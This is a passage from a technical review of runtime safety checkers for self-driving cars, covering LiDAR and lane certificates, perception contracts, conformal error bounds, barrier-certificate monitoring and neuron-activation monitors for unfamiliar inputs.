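The main certificate supports continuing straight ahead. The driving software first removes LiDAR points that have few neighbours, which are probably snowflakes. It then selects points that cover the lane ahead, arranged in rows because the LiDAR scans in rows.

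These points lie at different distances. To compare their positions, the checker projects them along the laser beams onto an imaginary upright plane at the car's stopping distance. It then makes three checks:

1. Distance: no point is closer than the stopping distance.
2. Spread: every row reaches from one edge of the lane to the other, and the rows together reach from the bottom of the required area to the top.
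3. Density: the gaps between neighbouring points in a row, and between neighbouring rows, stay within set limits. No point strays too far from the stated height of its row.

Suppose the stopping distance is 30 metres, the lane extends 1.8 metres to either side of its centre, and points in a row may be at most 0.5 metres apart. One row has nine points, all from readings of more than 40 metres. On the plane, their positions in metres from the centre are

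−1.9, −1.4, −1.0, −0.5, −0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8

The row reaches both edges and no gap exceeds 0.5 metres, so it passes.

Now suppose a motorcycle 25 metres ahead covers the positions from 0.1 to 0.7. The reading at 0.4 becomes 25 metres and fails the distance check. If the software leaves out that reading, the gap from −0.1 to 0.9 fails the density check. Choosing other points doesn't help, because even readings that just clear the motorcycle on either side are 0.6 metres apart.

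### From gaps to the size of an obstacle

Jackson and colleagues use what they call the line segment lemma to derive a guarantee about obstacles from the density check. Suppose the first point of a row lies on or beyond the left edge of the lane, the last lies on or beyond the right edge, and neighbouring points are at most δ apart. Then any segment between the edges that is longer than δ contains at least one of the points.

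To prove this, suppose some segment longer than δ contains no point. The row starts to the left of the segment and ends to its right, so somewhere a point on the left comes immediately before a point on the right. Those two neighbours are more than δ apart, which contradicts the assumption that no neighbours are.

The guarantee uses the lemma twice. Let g be the largest allowed gap between the heights of neighbouring rows, and let e be the most a point's height may differ from its row's height. Suppose an obstacle stands within the stopping distance, and its outline on the plane contains a rectangle wider than δ and taller than g + 2e.

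Trimming e from the top and bottom of the rectangle leaves a part taller than g, so by the lemma it contains the height of some row. Every point in that row lies between the top and bottom of the original rectangle, and, by the lemma again, at least one also lies between its sides. The beam to that point would have hit the obstacle and produced a reading shorter than the stopping distance, so the certificate would have failed the distance check.

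Jackson and colleagues give the minimum height as g + e, which is slightly too small. Points in one row can stray upwards while points in the row below stray downwards, so with g = 20 cm and e = 5 cm, the hole between them can be 30 cm tall instead of 25. The error is easy to correct and occurs in a step that they argued informally. The lemma, which they checked by computer, is correct.

An obstacle closer to the car has a larger outline on the plane, so the check can rule out smaller obstacles at short range. Richmond gives one setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, and at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, which she takes as the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At 96 metres, the certificate can therefore rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. Ruling out narrower obstacles would require more points.

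Because the beams all start from one sensor, they leave some space near the car uncovered. If the sensor is 2 metres above a flat road and the stopping distance is 30 metres, the lowest beam that can pass the distance check meets the road 30 metres away. Ten metres from the car, this beam is 1.3 metres above the road. A low, stationary obstacle would have caused a rejection earlier, when it was further away, but a small child who runs into the lane 10 metres ahead may not block any beam in the certificate.

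The guarantee also depends on where the stopping distance, the lane edges and the allowed gaps come from, because the proved code takes them as inputs. If faulty driving software could set the allowed gap to ten metres, the density check would be useless. Richmond fixed the distance and the size of the lane in advance, which was reasonable for a small car with a predictable speed. A real car would need a trusted measurement of its speed.

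### The proof and the model car

The verified checker has 32 lines of Python, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate. The ratio is almost 70, but 2,064 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 were written for the project. The software only filtered snow, though, and a real perception network would be far more complicated.

Jackson and colleagues described an earlier, 82-line version of the checker in 2020. They later required the driving software to sort the points and state the height of each row, which shortened the checker and removed Python's sorting function from the trusted base.

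Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code meets its specification. They wrote statements between the lines of the program and showed that each holds whenever the program reaches it. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check the line segment lemma for rows of 3 to 99 points. The general proof above has no such limit. The Python interpreter is still in the trusted base, and Jackson and colleagues expect that a production car would use a language better suited to verification.

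They tested the design on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. In one experiment, they dropped paper confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The software filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the certificate when there was enough clear space ahead. In another, they hung plastic cables in front of the car to represent fallen branches and altered the software to filter out the cables too. The missing points left a gap that was too wide, so the checker rejected the certificate.

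Under the researchers' own definitions, the confetti experiment is evidence that the checker is tolerant, and the cable experiment that it is sensitive. Richmond's thesis labels them correctly, but the 2021 paper swaps the labels. The experiments show that the mechanism can work, but two staged scenes give little indication of how often it would raise false alarms or miss hazards on a road. The car also ran an earlier version of the checker that nobody had proved correct, although Jackson and colleagues consider the two versions functionally indistinguishable.

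The method was fast enough for the LiDAR, which produced a scan every 50 milliseconds. Richmond's software reduced a scan of more than 25,000 points to a certificate of about 70. On a laptop, this cut the time for a check from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds but added 2.7 milliseconds to the driving software's running time.

### Signed readings

The argument fails if the driving software can make up readings. One protection is a secret number stored only in the LiDAR and the checker. For each reading, the LiDAR computes a short code from the reading, the time and the secret number, and the checker repeats the calculation. Without the secret number, the software can't produce a valid code for a false reading. Because the code also depends on the time, the software can't pass off an old reading of a clear road as a current one.

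Signing and verifying 100 points in this way took 1.4 milliseconds. Ed25519, a scheme that doesn't need a shared secret, took 18 milliseconds. Two other standard schemes took more than 500 milliseconds, far too slow for a scan every 50 milliseconds. Richmond and her collaborators measured these times in a simulation, and the model car's LiDAR did not sign its readings.

Jackson and colleagues did build signatures into a separate test with dashcam images. They wrote four malicious programs, which proposed false lane lines, altered the image or its timestamp, reused old images, or sent nothing. The checker detected all four. It accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old and ordered a stop if no certificate arrived for that long. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 24 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a real design would have to add that distance to the stopping distance or use a shorter limit. Signatures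 also don't protect against physical tricks, such as a reflective surface on the road that deflects the laser.

### Lane lines

The LiDAR certificate can show that the lane is clear only if the driving software has located the lane correctly. If the software places the lane a metre too far to the left, the certificate covers the wrong strip of road. Jackson and colleagues therefore designed a second certificate, which contains a signed camera image and two curves for the proposed lane lines as seen from above.

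The checker first tests whether the curves are roughly parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway. It then tests whether they match the image by picking out edges and bright areas, projecting the curves into the camera's view, and calculating how well each curve fits the markings. The fit must be best at the proposed line and exceed a threshold.

Jackson and colleagues tested the checker on recorded drives with openpilot, including drives on city streets and on a rainy night. It caught several errors in openpilot's lane detection, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also raised false alarms, for example when cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lines or when a line was badly faded. Jackson and colleagues argue that the evidence was already lacking in these cases and the certificate only exposed this, and that self-driving cars may require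 better road markings. They may be right, but a car that stops at every faded line would be hard to use and sometimes dangerous. They don't report how often the checker missed errors or raised false alarms, so the test doesn't show whether the balance between the two is acceptable.

Checking an image took 0.18 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers more than 5 metres. Jackson and colleagues expect that optimisation would solve this.

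A harder problem is that, for images, checking a result is much closer in complexity to finding it. The checker has 325 lines of code, about a third as many as the simple lane finder on the model car. Nobody has proved it correct, and a proof would show only that it calculates the fit correctly, not that a good fit means there is a lane line. Unlike a LiDAR reading, which has a direct physical meaning, a bright pixel could be paint or sunlight.

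Jackson and colleagues discuss a Tesla that nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because it mistook a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. To catch such errors, they added LiDAR points to the certificate and had the checker test whether the proposed line lies on the ground. In an experiment, they put one line of tape on the floor and attached another to a raised platform, so that the pair looked plausible in the camera image, and the checker rejected the pair.

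This test requires knowing where the ground is. The driving software supplied that too, so its ground detection was part of the trusted base. Richmond therefore also designed a certificate for the ground. It contains points from the LiDAR's lowest row and a dense patch of points elsewhere on the road, which together determine a plane. In a basic test on one scan, the checker accepted a valid certificate and rejected two invalid ones. But the software sometimes needed more than 20 seconds to produce a certificate, and the method assumes that the road is flat.

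### A certificate for the whole scene

The certificate that Guajardo and colleagues designed covers moving objects as well as an empty lane. The driving software divides the LiDAR points into objects, gives each object a velocity, and marks which points belong to the ground. The checker then tests five things:

1. Each object's points form a chain without large gaps.
2. The points of an object move at similar velocities.
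3. Every cell of a grid in front of the car contains at least one point.
4. Points marked as ground are at ground level.
5. No object is within the stopping distance, given its velocity and the car's.

The first two checks can catch software that has merged a pedestrian with a nearby car. The third, like the earlier density check, catches missing objects.

Guajardo and colleagues tested the certificate on four kinds of scene in a driving simulator. One was based on the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. In the simulation, the software identified the bicycle as an object, but the checker found the bicycle too close for the car's speed and would have triggered emergency braking.

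The checks don't detect when the software has split one object into several. They can wrongly reject a surface that the beams strike at a shallow angle, because neighbouring points on it may be far apart. They also don't handle noise or missing readings.

The third check also raises a problem with missing returns. Beams that point at the sky never return, so the certificate represents them as points at an infinite distance. But a very dark surface can also absorb a pulse and return nothing, so counting a missing return as clear space weakens the rule that only the presence of readings may count as evidence.

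### When the evidence is missing or misleading

The empty-lane certificate rules out only obstacles that are wide enough and tall enough. A thin pole can stand between two points in a row. The width of that gap is partly a choice, because a certificate with more points would leave narrower gaps. The arm of a parking barrier can lie between two rows. That gap comes from the sensor, so any checker that uses the same LiDAR scan would have no reading from the arm.

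The certificate also contains no information about what an obstacle is made of. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole, so the checker stops the car for both. Watching how an object moves might help tell them apart, but the checker checks each certificate independently of earlier ones.

False alarms can also come from the driving software. If a bug prevents it from assembling a good certificate, the checker will reject a safe action. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit this is more problematic when stopping is risky, as it is on a motorway.

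This qualifies their claim that certified control meets all three demands. The small checker can be verified, and it can catch hazards within its limits even if the network is bad. But its tolerance depends on how reliably the unproved software finds evidence, so a poor filter would stop the car repeatedly in a snowstorm.

Jackson and colleagues say the most fundamental assumption of certified control is that a logical safety argument can justify the design of the driving software. There may be no such argument for a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, and such a network produces no intermediate interpretation to put in a certificate. This matters less for the empty-lane certificate, because the checker doesn't need to know how the software chose its action. A separate, unproved program could select the LiDAR points. A car with only cameras,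 though, would have no equally direct evidence to select.

### Later work on certificates

MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, a project page last updated in April 2022, reports that the team was testing its LiDAR checker in a simulator and had filed a patent. Little work appears to have been published since then on certificates that let a small checker catch obstacles that a driving network misses.

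A related line of research is called certifiable perception. MIT MechE's *Making self-driving cars safer through keener robot perception* profiles Yang, who works on it with Luca Carlone. In this approach, an algorithm that estimates a quantity such as an object's position can also prove that no other estimate fits the data better. The proof shows that the algorithm found the best fit, but that estimate can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

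Certificates have made more progress in software, where the checker has the complete problem. *PastaLean* (2026) describes a tool that looks for type errors in Python programs, such as using text where a number is needed. The tool records the evidence for each conclusion in a certificate. A 6,400-line engine produces the certificate, and the trusted part that checks it has 280 lines plus some supporting definitions.

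*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* shows that a proof of a checker can miss errors in the code that reports its result. In one test, the developers swapped the instructions that report acceptance and rejection. The altered checker still passed formal verification, yet it printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. They then extended the proof to cover the function that reports the result. The hand proof of the 32-line LiDAR checker similarly ends when the program returns true or false, so it doesn't cover the code that has to turn "false" into a command to brake.

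## Bounding the network's error and acting on the worst case

The checkers described so far measure distance with LiDAR. A car that has only cameras must get its distances from the network. Its checker can allow for the network's errors by treating the output as a set of possible true states. If the network estimates that the car in front is 30 metres away, the checker might treat the true distance as anywhere from 22 to 34 metres and choose an action that is safe over the whole range. Errors within the range then do no harm, so the safety argument depends on showing that the range is wide enough.

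### Perception contracts

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe the range with a perception contract. For each true state x, the contract M(x) is the set of outputs that the network may produce in that state. With R as the recoverable set, the contract has two conditions:

1. Conformance: whenever the car is in R, the network's output lies in M(x), in all the environmental conditions that the contract covers.
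2. Correctness: from every state x in R, the controller keeps the car in R, whichever output in M(x) it receives.

If correctness and conformance both hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it. Engineers can hope to prove correctness because it concerns only distances, speeds and commands. Conformance concerns what the network does with real images.

Suppose a network may report a gap up to 4 metres too short or 8 metres too long, so that M(d) runs from d − 4 to d + 8. A car travelling at 25 metres per second is following one travelling at 15, and both can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. If both brake fully, the front car travels 15 metres and the rear car 41.7, so the gap must be at least 26.7 metres to avoid a collision. The checker decides every tenth of a second, and the rear car covers 2.5 metres in that time, so the checker can let it hold its speed only if the gap is at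 least 29.2 metres.

At a true gap of 27 metres, the contract allows any report from 23 to 35 metres. A controller that brakes only for reports below 29.2 metres may fail to brake at this gap, so it doesn't meet the correctness condition. A controller that brakes for every report below 37.2 metres meets the condition.

Engineers can also use a contract to find the conditions in which a system is safe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Refining Perception Contracts* for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Their method can also find conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

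### Inverting the contract

A contract gives the possible outputs for a known state. At runtime the checker knows the output and needs the possible states, so it has to use the inverse:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which M(x) contains y

A report of 30 metres is possible when d − 4 ≤ 30 ≤ d + 8, so the gap is between 22 and 34 metres. At 22 metres, the rear car could not avoid a collision if the front car braked fully. But if the car started in R and every earlier decision kept it there, the gap must still be at least 26.7 metres. The checker therefore acts as if the gap were 26.7 metres and brakes fully. Full braking is safe at 26.7 metres and also at 34.

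Miao and colleagues prove the general result. They rank states by risk and assume that any action that keeps a state in R also keeps less risky states in R. They also assume that the controller would be safe with perfect perception. If the network conforms, the true state is in both M⁻¹(y) and R. The checker picks the riskiest state in this overlap, and the controller has a safe action for it. The true state is no riskier, so the action is safe there too.

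This proof uses conformance but not correctness. If the original controller were already safe for everything M allows, it wouldn't need correcting.

The assumption about risk is natural for braking but can fail for steering. A car that appears to be near the left edge of its lane may have to steer right, which is dangerous if it is actually near the right edge.

Acting on the worst case also requires more road space. With perfect perception, the car in the example could hold its speed at a gap of 29.2 metres. With this contract, it may have to brake at any gap below 41.2 metres, because the network might report a 41.2-metre gap as 37.2 metres, which it might also report when the true gap is 29.2 metres.

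A useful contract has to rule out missed vehicles, and someone has to show that the network complies. If M(28) includes the output "no car", the inverse of "no car" includes 28 metres, and the checker has to brake on every empty road. A bigger safety margin can't allow for missed vehicles for the same reason.

### Cruise control in rain and fog

Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Two networks detected the vehicle and the lane, and a depth camera helped turn their output into distances. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of which the researchers chose because they were difficult.

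The car completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but with the networks it completed only the nine in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than it did with perfect perception. The nine clear-weather runs remained safe.

In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the inverse, so the theorem didn't apply. One of the three steering controllers was involved in nine of these failures and another in none, although all three used the same networks and inverse. The choice of controller therefore seems to affect how much harm a violation does.

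The inverse was wrong because it was itself learned. Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated runs on one input give a spread of answers. The checker takes these answers as the set of possible states. They trained the network on about 5,000 pairs of reported and true states from three hours of simulated driving. On scenarios outside the training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

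The checker thus contains a small network that nobody has proved correct. Its input is a few numbers instead of an image, so a verification tool could probably prove some properties of its output. But the tool could not prove that the true distance lies in the range the network outputs, because that depends on the camera, the weather and the larger networks.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) also trained a network to produce the set, in this case an ellipsoid around the estimated position of a landing pad. The training penalises volume, because an ellipsoid that covered the whole room would always contain the pad but would be useless. On test data, the pad was outside the ellipsoid less than 0.2% of the time. A small drone that used these ellipsoids landed safely, while one without them failed. However, these results are weak evidence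 about the errors of deep networks, because the drone found the pad with a conventional program that recognises a printed marker, and most of the error came from poor synchronisation between sensors.

Sun and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how often the ellipsoid is wrong, but the bound is loose. One of its terms is 12(L/α)√(p/N), where p is the number of weights, N is the number of training samples, L measures how sensitive the result is to the weights, and α is a training setting. If L/α is 1 and there are 100 samples for every weight, this term alone is 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

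### Filters that allow for measurement error

A filter that adjusts commands instead of replacing them can apply the same caution. The filter described earlier keeps the safety margin h from shrinking faster than kh. If the reported distance may be too long by up to ε, the true margin may be only h − ε, so the filter has to lower that limit to k(h − ε). For a car at 20 metres per second approaching a stopped truck, with k = 1, the original filter forbids acceleration at 46.7 metres or less. A filter that allows for an error of up to 8 metres forbids it at a reported distance of 54.7 metres or less.

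Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general version. An error in the state can also make the effect of a command uncertain, so their condition on a command u is

ḣ − ε(A + B|u|) ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change in the estimated state, and α(h) generalises kh. The constants A and B measure how much the terms of the condition can differ between neighbouring states. When B is above zero, a stronger command needs a larger allowance.

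If ε is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues note that in practice designers often let the controller violate it at a penalty, which gives up the guarantee just when perception is at its worst. The theorem also assumes each measurement determines the state uniquely. A single camera doesn't meet this assumption, as the example of the truck and its scale model showed. The method needs a true value for ε, which designers must assume or estimate from data. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway.

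### Estimating the bound from recorded errors

Conformal prediction turns a collection of recorded errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It needs no knowledge of how the network works or how its errors are distributed. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic method. Engineers collect K images for which they know the true distance, and calculate how far the network overestimated each one. They sort these errors from smallest to largest, choose a failure probability δ, and use the error in position

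p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The error on a new image exceeds this bound with probability at most δ.

With 99 images and δ = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 8 metres, the probability that a new distance estimate is too long by more than 8 metres is at most 5%. This holds if the new error and the 99 old ones all arose in the same way, because the new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ordered from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it is among the five largest of the 100.

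The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Just under one in ten sets of 99 images would give a bound that fails on more than 8% of new images.

A smaller failure probability δ requires much more data. If p is larger than K, the formula gives an infinite bound, which is correct but useless. To avoid this, K must be at least 1/δ − 1, so a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 images. With exactly that many images, the bound is the largest error among them, so a single missed truck could make it too large to be useful.

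A larger δ needs fewer images but allows many errors. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a 1% error rate means about 1,080 bad frames an hour. The car moves less than a metre during a single bad frame, but errors tend to come in runs, for instance while the sun is shining into the lens. The formula doesn't distinguish a thousand isolated errors from a continuous run lasting 36 seconds.

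Engineers can instead require a bound that holds throughout a drive. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which calibrates each time step separately and divides the allowed failure probability among the steps. To limit the chance of any failure in an hour to 1%, this method allows each of the 108,000 frames a failure chance of only about one in 10.8 million. Calibrating each frame to that level would take about 10.8 million recorded drives.

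Treating a whole drive as one sample and recording only its largest error requires far less data. Then 99 one-hour drives are enough for a 1% failure probability per drive. The bound is the largest error in all 99 hours, so it will probably be large, and the checker will often brake unnecessarily.

### When the new images differ from the old

The argument about the 100 places assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the errors is equally likely. Independent samples from the same source meet this condition, but successive frames from one drive generally don't, because a frame with a large error is likely to be followed by another.

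A change of conditions also breaks the assumption. If the engineers recorded all 99 images on clear days and the car then drives into fog, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In thick fog, it might exceed all the old errors nearly every time. The formula would still give 8 metres, with no indication that the figure no longer applies, so the car would need a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

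A checker can change the conditions under which its guarantee was calibrated. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied a checker for an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera. The checker permits an action only if the action is safe for every state in a conformal set. Ruling out some actions changes which positions the aircraft reaches and therefore which images the camera records, so a guarantee calibrated without the checker may not hold once the checker is running. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the checker in place, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

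In their simulation, raising the required coverage from 95% to 99% or more made the sets larger and reduced the chance that the aircraft left the taxiway or turned too far. But it also made it more likely that no action was safe for every state in the set. At 95%, the aircraft completed its task more often than it did with a checker that took the network's output as correct, but at the higher levels it completed the task less often because it got stuck so frequently.

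Calculating separate bounds for different states can make them tighter. Geng and colleagues point out that images may blur at high speed and LiDAR beams may be reflected away when the sensor faces certain directions. They divide the possible states into regions and calibrate each separately. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave a much narrower range of predicted motion than bounds that varied only with time. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a similar method for robots that follow a leader by camera, because errors grow as the leader nears the edge of the image.

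### Certificates from a vision monitor

A bound that holds for 90% of all moments can still fail at many of the dangerous ones. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data from monitors that estimate safety margins from images and subtract a conformal allowance. A monitor certifies a moment as safe only if the remaining margin is positive.

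They calibrated two monitors on 1,066 recorded traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset and tested them on 567 others, each 8.8 seconds long. The images were simple overhead drawings made from the recorded positions, which made the task easier than reading real camera images. The first guarantee they tested had a 90% chance of holding at a randomly chosen moment in a scene.

Both monitors met this guarantee in the tests, but for one safety condition, the less cautious monitor certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments as safe. The condition held 96% of the time, so these errors made up only about 1.3% of all moments, well within the 10% failure rate that the guarantee allows.

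Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitors so that all the bounds in a scene hold at the same time with 90% probability. This removed every false certificate in the test, but the share of moments that the same monitor certified fell from 85% to 52%. For another condition, which actually held 62% of the time, the share fell from 33% to 4%. A checker that enforced this second condition by intervening whenever it lacked a certificate would almost never let the car drive.

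### Testing a learned safety proof while the system runs

Sometimes engineers learn the safety argument itself from data, in the form of a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever harm is occurring, and never rises on average as the system moves. If B starts at 0.05, the system has at most a 5% chance of ever coming to harm. But when a program learns B from examples, B may rise on average in some states, or may start to do so when operating conditions change.

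Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test this condition during operation. The method resembles a gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that B will rise. After each step, the monitor multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(B_new − B_old)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the step and small enough that the money can't become negative. If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching £1/α is at most α. An alarm at £10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of being false, however often the monitor looks at the total. If B keeps rising and each bet increases the money by 20%, the alarm comes after 13 steps.

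The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm, in 180 runs with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs. When the alarm locked the arm, the number fell to 19. In some of those runs, the arm left within 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm. Completed tasks also fell slightly, from 12 to 10.

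The threshold was lowered early in each run of this test so that alarms would come sooner. This raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although none occurred in the runs without a fault. Nineteen runs were unsafe, compared with 40 under the constant threshold.

The method assumes that the monitor observes the true state, and Cao and colleagues leave systems with a partly hidden state to future work. If a perception network supplies the state and misses a truck, the monitor calculates B from the wrong distance, and B may not rise.

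### Watching the assumptions of an earlier proof

A proof made before deployment can also simply assume a bound on the network's error. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose monitoring such assumptions during operation. In their example, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline on the seabed and avoids obstacles. The proof of its safety assumes, among other things, that:

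- the vehicle started in a state that the proof covers;
- it responds to commands as the model predicts;
- its estimates of the distance and direction of the pipeline have limited errors;
- its obstacle detector misses nothing, reports nothing that isn't there, and measures distance with limited error.

A strong current could break the second assumption, and murky water could break the third and fourth. The monitor can avoid some false alarms by ignoring assumptions that don't matter at the moment. For instance, the accuracy of obstacle distances is irrelevant when the vehicle has detected no obstacle.

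The true distances are unknown at runtime, so each monitor can give only a probability that its assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) extends the proposal by combining these probabilities. The simplest way is to multiply them, so confidences of 90% and 80% give a combined confidence of 72%. The product can be too low when assumptions fail together. Suppose two assumptions fail only in murky water, and they both fail there, 10% of the time overall. Both then hold 90% of the time, but multiplication gives 81%.

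Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the combined monitor never overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by more than e, it never overstates the chance of safety by more than e either. This holds because the system is always safe when the assumptions hold, and may also be safe when they don't. But the result relies on the monitors being well calibrated, which engineers have to establish from data.

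In a simulated test with the underwater vehicle, the product of two monitors' outputs overstated the vehicle's chance of staying safe by up to about 18 percentage points. Squaring the product removed this overstatement on average. But the typical gap between the estimated and actual chance of safety rose from 11 to 24 points, so a vehicle that relied on the squared product would abandon many safe missions.

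### Measured conformance

If engineers could prove that the network conforms to its contract, the theorem about acting on the riskiest state would guarantee that the car never leaves the recoverable set in the conditions covered. When they measure conformance instead, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of leaving the set is at most the chance that the network violates its contract at some point. With a violation rate of 1% per frame, adding up the chances gives an upper bound of 100% after 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. The real risk is much lower, because most violations happen when the gap is long or the error is on the safe side, but the theorem doesn't show how much lower.

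A bound calibrated on whole drives gives a more useful limit but requires a lot of data. To show by this method that violations occur in at most one hour of driving in a million, engineers would need 999,999 recorded hours with known true distances, or about 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Testing the whole car imposes the same kind of burden, but calibrating the bound lets engineers learn something from every frame instead of waiting for crashes.

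The proof is still useful because it reduces a question about all possible images to one about errors in metres, which engineers can measure. But the network is again part of the trusted base, so runtime assurance loses some of its original appeal. A manufacturer that retrains its network every week can keep the proof about the controller, but it has to measure the new network's errors each time. It can run the new network on old recordings, as long as it didn't use them to train or select that network. Those recordings may still lack the situations that the new network will steer the car into.

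## Detecting inputs the network was not trained for

An error bound measured on clear days may fail without warning in fog, so a car also needs a way to detect unfamiliar ("out of distribution") images. Many researchers have built checkers that compare the network's internal activity on the current image with its activity on the training images, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. The car can then slow down or switch to its fallback. These checkers need neither LiDAR nor a specification of the correct output.

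### Recording which neurons switch on

Each neuron in a ReLU network outputs either zero or a positive number, so each image produces a pattern of "off" and "on" neurons in every layer. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used these patterns to recognise familiar images. They chose a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of the scene.

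After training, the developers run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store the patterns of all the images it classifies correctly. During operation, the monitor compares each new pattern with those stored for the class the network has chosen. It raises an alarm if the pattern differs from all of them in more than a set number of neurons.

Suppose the layer has four neurons, and the training images of clear roads produced only the patterns 1100 and 1101, where 1 means "on". If the monitor allows one difference, it accepts eight of the 16 possible patterns. The network now classifies three new images as "road clear":

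- An overturned lorry produces 0011, which differs from the nearest stored pattern in three places. The monitor raises an alarm, and the network is indeed wrong.
- An empty road at sunset produces 1011, which differs from 1101 in two places. The monitor raises an alarm, but the network is right.
- A white truck against a bright sky produces 1100, the same pattern as an empty road. The monitor stays silent, and the car hits the truck.

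Allowing two differences would prevent the false alarm at sunset, but the monitor would then accept 14 of the 16 patterns.

A real layer has many more neurons. Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure that lets the monitor check a new pattern by reading each bit at most once, however many patterns the diagram holds. This works for up to about 200 neurons. In larger layers, they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the chosen class.

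The storage never loses a pattern, so an alarm means that no correctly classified training image of that class produced this pattern or one within the allowed distance. This is certain, whereas a statistical claim depends on the test data resembling conditions on the road. But the output can be correct despite an alarm or wrong without one.

### How many errors the patterns revealed

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits, using a layer of 40 neurons. Their percentages correspond to the following counts for 10,000 test images, of which the network misclassified 119.

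| Differences allowed | Alarms | Alarms that were errors | Errors without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues point out that the last setting raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and that nearly a third of its alarms correspond to an error. However, it misses 84% of the errors.

Forty neurons can form about a trillion patterns. With 60,000 training images and two differences allowed, the monitor accepts at most 49 million of them, or 0.005%. The 100 missed errors all produced accepted patterns, so the network's activity on these images closely resembled its activity on images it had classified correctly.

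In a second test, on stop signs, 54.5% of the alarms at the most tolerant setting were for actual network errors, a much higher share than in the first test. But the sample appears to have been small, since the percentages fit 240 images with 11 alarms, six of them for errors.

### Boxes around neuron values

An on/off pattern doesn't distinguish a neuron that outputs 0.01 from one that outputs 90. A box monitor instead records the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training data and raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) report in their tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, that two groups proposed box monitors at about the same time.

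A single box can contain a lot of empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two neurons and five training points:

(1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5)

The box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. A new image at (0.9, 0.9) is inside the box, although it is far from all five points. If the developers first group the points into two clusters and draw a box around each, the boxes cover only an eighth of the original area, and the new image raises an alarm.

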